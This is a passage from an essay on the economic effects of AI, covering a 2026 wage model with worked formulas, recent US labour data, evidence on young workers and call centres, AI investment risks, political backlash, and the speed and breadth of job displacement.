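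In one set of scenarios from this work, AI reaches that level within 5 to 20 years. Output grows more than tenfold over 20 years, or about 12% a year, while wages first rise and then collapse. The history of farming, steam and electricity provides no test of this claim, because each of those technologies left most tasks to people.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, draws a more hopeful lesson from the past. He and his colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. He has also argued that AI could let people with less training do work that now requires an expert, as nurse practitioners came to do some of the work of doctors. He presents this as a possibility that depends on people designing AI well, not as a forecast. But *New Frontiers* also found that automation had eroded demand for labour more strongly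 in the last four decades than before.

The White House report relies on Autor's research and on Jevons' paradox, the observation that people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use. Its example is radiologists, who are in record demand despite predictions that AI would replace them. But rising demand adds jobs only if it grows faster than productivity. If AI lets a radiologist read scans twice as fast, hospitals need more radiologists only if they order more than twice as many scans.

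### A 2026 model of wages

Korinek's argument is about an economy in which AI can do everything. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model the more immediate case, in which AI replaces some workers while others build it. They divide workers into three groups:

- **Substitutable workers**, such as routine coders and customer service staff, do jobs that AI can do. Some of them can also help to build AI.
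- **Complementary workers**, such as software architects and machine learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere.
- **Final-goods workers**, such as nurses and managers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

In one of the paper's examples each group has the same size, which counts as 1, and every group earns the same wage before AI. If a share *s* of the substitutable workers and a share *c* of the complementary workers move into building AI, the quantity of AI they produce is

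*Q* = *A* × *s*^(1/2) × *c*^(1/2)

where *A* is the productivity of AI. One unit of AI does the job of one substitutable worker, so the economy's output is

*Y* = (1 − *s* + *Q*)^(1/3) × (1 − *c*)^(1/3)

The final-goods workers drop out of the formula because there is always exactly 1 of them.

Half a substitutable worker and half a complementary worker together make *A*/2 units of AI. While *A* is below 2, that AI replaces less than one worker, so nobody builds it. Once *A* passes 2, AI is cheaper than a substitutable worker, and firms start to switch. From then on, substitutable workers cannot be paid more than the price of the AI that could replace them, and that price keeps falling. The ratio of complementary to substitutable pay is (*A*/2)². The transition ends when *A* reaches about 3.5, by which point every substitutable worker has moved into building AI.

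The table, worked out from the paper's formulas, shows output and pay along the way, with the level before AI set to 100.

| | *A* | Output | Substitutable pay | Complementary pay | Final-goods pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption begins | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| During the transition | 3.0 | 105 | 65 | 146 | 105 |
| Transition ends | 3.5 | 110 | 55 | 165 | 110 |
| Substitutable pay recovers | 20.8 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

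Output thus rises by 10% while a third of the workforce takes a 45% pay cut. Their pay then grows in line with output, but it doesn't recover until the economy has doubled, which would take about thirty years at America's present growth rate. In another version, where only workers who complement AI can build it, the pay of workers AI can replace never stops falling.

The losses are avoidable in the model. At the end of the transition, a tax of about 27% on complementary workers' pay would bring substitutable workers back up to 100 and still leave complementary workers at 120. Jackson and Kanik show that the tax rate needed to prevent any loss can rise at first and later fall, because output eventually grows faster than the shortfall. Sharing the gains in fixed proportions would need a tax that rises throughout the transition. They also find that retraining moves people into the better-paid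 group but doesn't narrow the pay gap between the two groups. If one firm controlled AI, it would charge more, which would slow adoption and soften the pay cuts but leave less to share.

The model makes the important simplifying assumptions that everyone always has a job and that moving from a call centre to an AI laboratory takes no time. It assigns all income to workers, so it cannot show owners gaining at workers' expense, which was the central issue in the dispute between Allen and Crafts. It also leaves out new kinds of work. The Anthropic model can produce unemployment because displaced workers must search for jobs, but its results depend heavily on how much work it assumes AI will take over.

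### Jobs and pay in late 2026

So far the American labour market looks nothing like the extreme scenario. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month instead of adding the roughly 90,000 that economists had expected. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so roughly as many people were in work as the year before.

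Hourly pay rose by 3.0% while prices rose by 3.7%, so real wages are falling while output grows. It is much too soon to call this an Engels' pause, although the pattern is the same. The IMF expects oil prices to average 41% more in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because of the war in the Middle East, and that alone would squeeze real wages.

The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in less exposed jobs. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than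 if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. There is no such gap among experienced workers.

Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff. Employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising in jobs where they use it to help them do the task themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they compare jobs that need similar levels of education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Critics have blamed higher interest rates, which hit technology firms hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates do not explain why young workers in particular lost out. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard is harder to answer,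 because it found a similar fall among young workers that was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI.

If AI is reducing employment among young workers, the pattern is familiar. Handloom weaving shrank mainly because young people stopped entering it, and German factories hired fewer young workers as robots arrived. When American cities switched to dial telephones, though, young women found other work almost at once. Young workers today have not fully made that shift. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown.

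Call centres are a second early case. The workforce-data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Call centres and similar firms in the Philippines still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association. If they start to shrink too, the workers who lose their jobs will live in countries with little unemployment pay and no claim on the taxes of the firms that make the AI, much as India's spinners had no claim on taxes paid in Lancashire.

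### Investment and debt

AI spending is supporting the world economy but also adding to its risks. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports the IMF's view that the AI boom is offsetting the damage from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. IMF officials also warned that AI share prices could fall and that debts are growing, including money that firms have borrowed to build AI.

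Jassem (2026), in *Just how big is $6 trillion?*, reports that AI companies will need about $6 trillion in yearly revenue by 2031 to cover their costs, more than the output of any country except the United States and China. Customers will pay that much only if AI is worth at least as much to them.

One estimate makes this look difficult. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Generate $2.52 Trillion Annually* estimates that AI could create that much value worldwide each year, and that a 30% rise in deployment costs would cut this by $850 billion. If that reduction is entirely extra cost, firms would be spending about $2.8 trillion a year on deployment to get about $5.4 trillion in benefits. Even if AI companies received all of those benefits, they would get less than $6 trillion. Unless AI turns out to be worth much more than this estimate, some investors will lose a great deal of money.

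If they do, the harm to everyone else will depend largely on how much of the boom was financed with debt, and on whether it leaves behind the useful infrastructure that Carlota Perez's theory relies on.

### The political backlash

The Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge expects AI to provoke rebellions "on a scale we have never seen before." In one poll he cites, 66% of American voters said they were afraid of AI. In another, 40% of Americans feared losing a job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. Local opponents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and police in San Francisco reportedly found a man with kerosene and a list of AI executives' addresses.

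Economic revolutions have not always brought powerful backlashes, although Wooldridge says they have. Britain's hand spinners lost more work than any other group but caused hardly any trouble, and unrest in poor countries follows slumps more often than booms. The order of events is unusual this time. The Luddites and the Swing rioters attacked machines that had already cut their pay or taken their winter work. Today's opposition has grown while unemployment is 4.0%, and much of it concerns the electricity, water and land that data centres use whether or not AI takes anybody's job.

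People can also vote now, as few Luddites could. Voting lets people express anger without violence and gives politicians a reason to act before the losses are large. But voters could stop useful projects along with harmful ones.

### Speed

The historical comparison is weakest on speed. Handloom weaving and American farm work took decades to shrink. If careers last forty years, retirement removes about 10% of the workforce in four years. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030, which retirements could easily absorb. In the substantial scenario it does 12%, slightly more than retirements would cover even if the losses were spread evenly. In the extreme scenario it does nearly a third.

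Those figures are assumptions about the future, and there is no past example of firms reorganising a third of an economy's work in four years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that the extreme case would probably need AI systems that can improve themselves. The old technologies remain a good guide if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly firms change, but if firms change ten times faster than they expect, we can learn little from those technologies about how people would cope.

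### Breadth

Dial telephones eliminated so few jobs in each city that other local employers could absorb the loss. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, estimates that AI will eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide.

Small savings of labour spread over many tasks don't ruin any single trade, and most of Georgieva's 40% may turn out to be changes of that kind. Large savings across many occupations would cause trouble, because displaced workers would have fewer places to go. A weaver's daughter could go into domestic service, and a displaced car worker could look for a job in a hospital, but a paralegal who loses work to AI might turn to accounting, translation or customer support and find AI there too. Nursing, building and other physical work would still need people, but those occupations would have to grow very quickly, and somebody would have to pay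 for the training.

### Whether machines would do the new tasks as well

New tasks restored workers' share of income after past automation. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks, if machines took half of the eight new tasks as soon as they appeared, total wages would reach only 56.7, below their old level of 60. The recovery that Autor describes depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, as they were with steam, electricity and most uses of computers.

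When tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms, nobody found new tasks for the animals, however much the farms produced. Anthropic (2026) accepts in its policy framework that AI may become a "general substitute for human labor", which would put human workers in a similar position.

Unlike horses, people can own things and pass laws. In the extreme scenario, the extra output in 2030 would be about $30,000 for every American, so the country could easily afford to compensate everyone who lost work. NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Clark urging policymakers to "get ready to spend". It is less certain that they would. Workers have often won a share of the gains because employers needed them, and a strike would be no threat if the economy no longer needed their labour. Korinek and Stephanie Bell warned in *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) that growing inequality could then weaken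 democracy itself, leaving people who had lost their wages with less power to vote for a share of the output.
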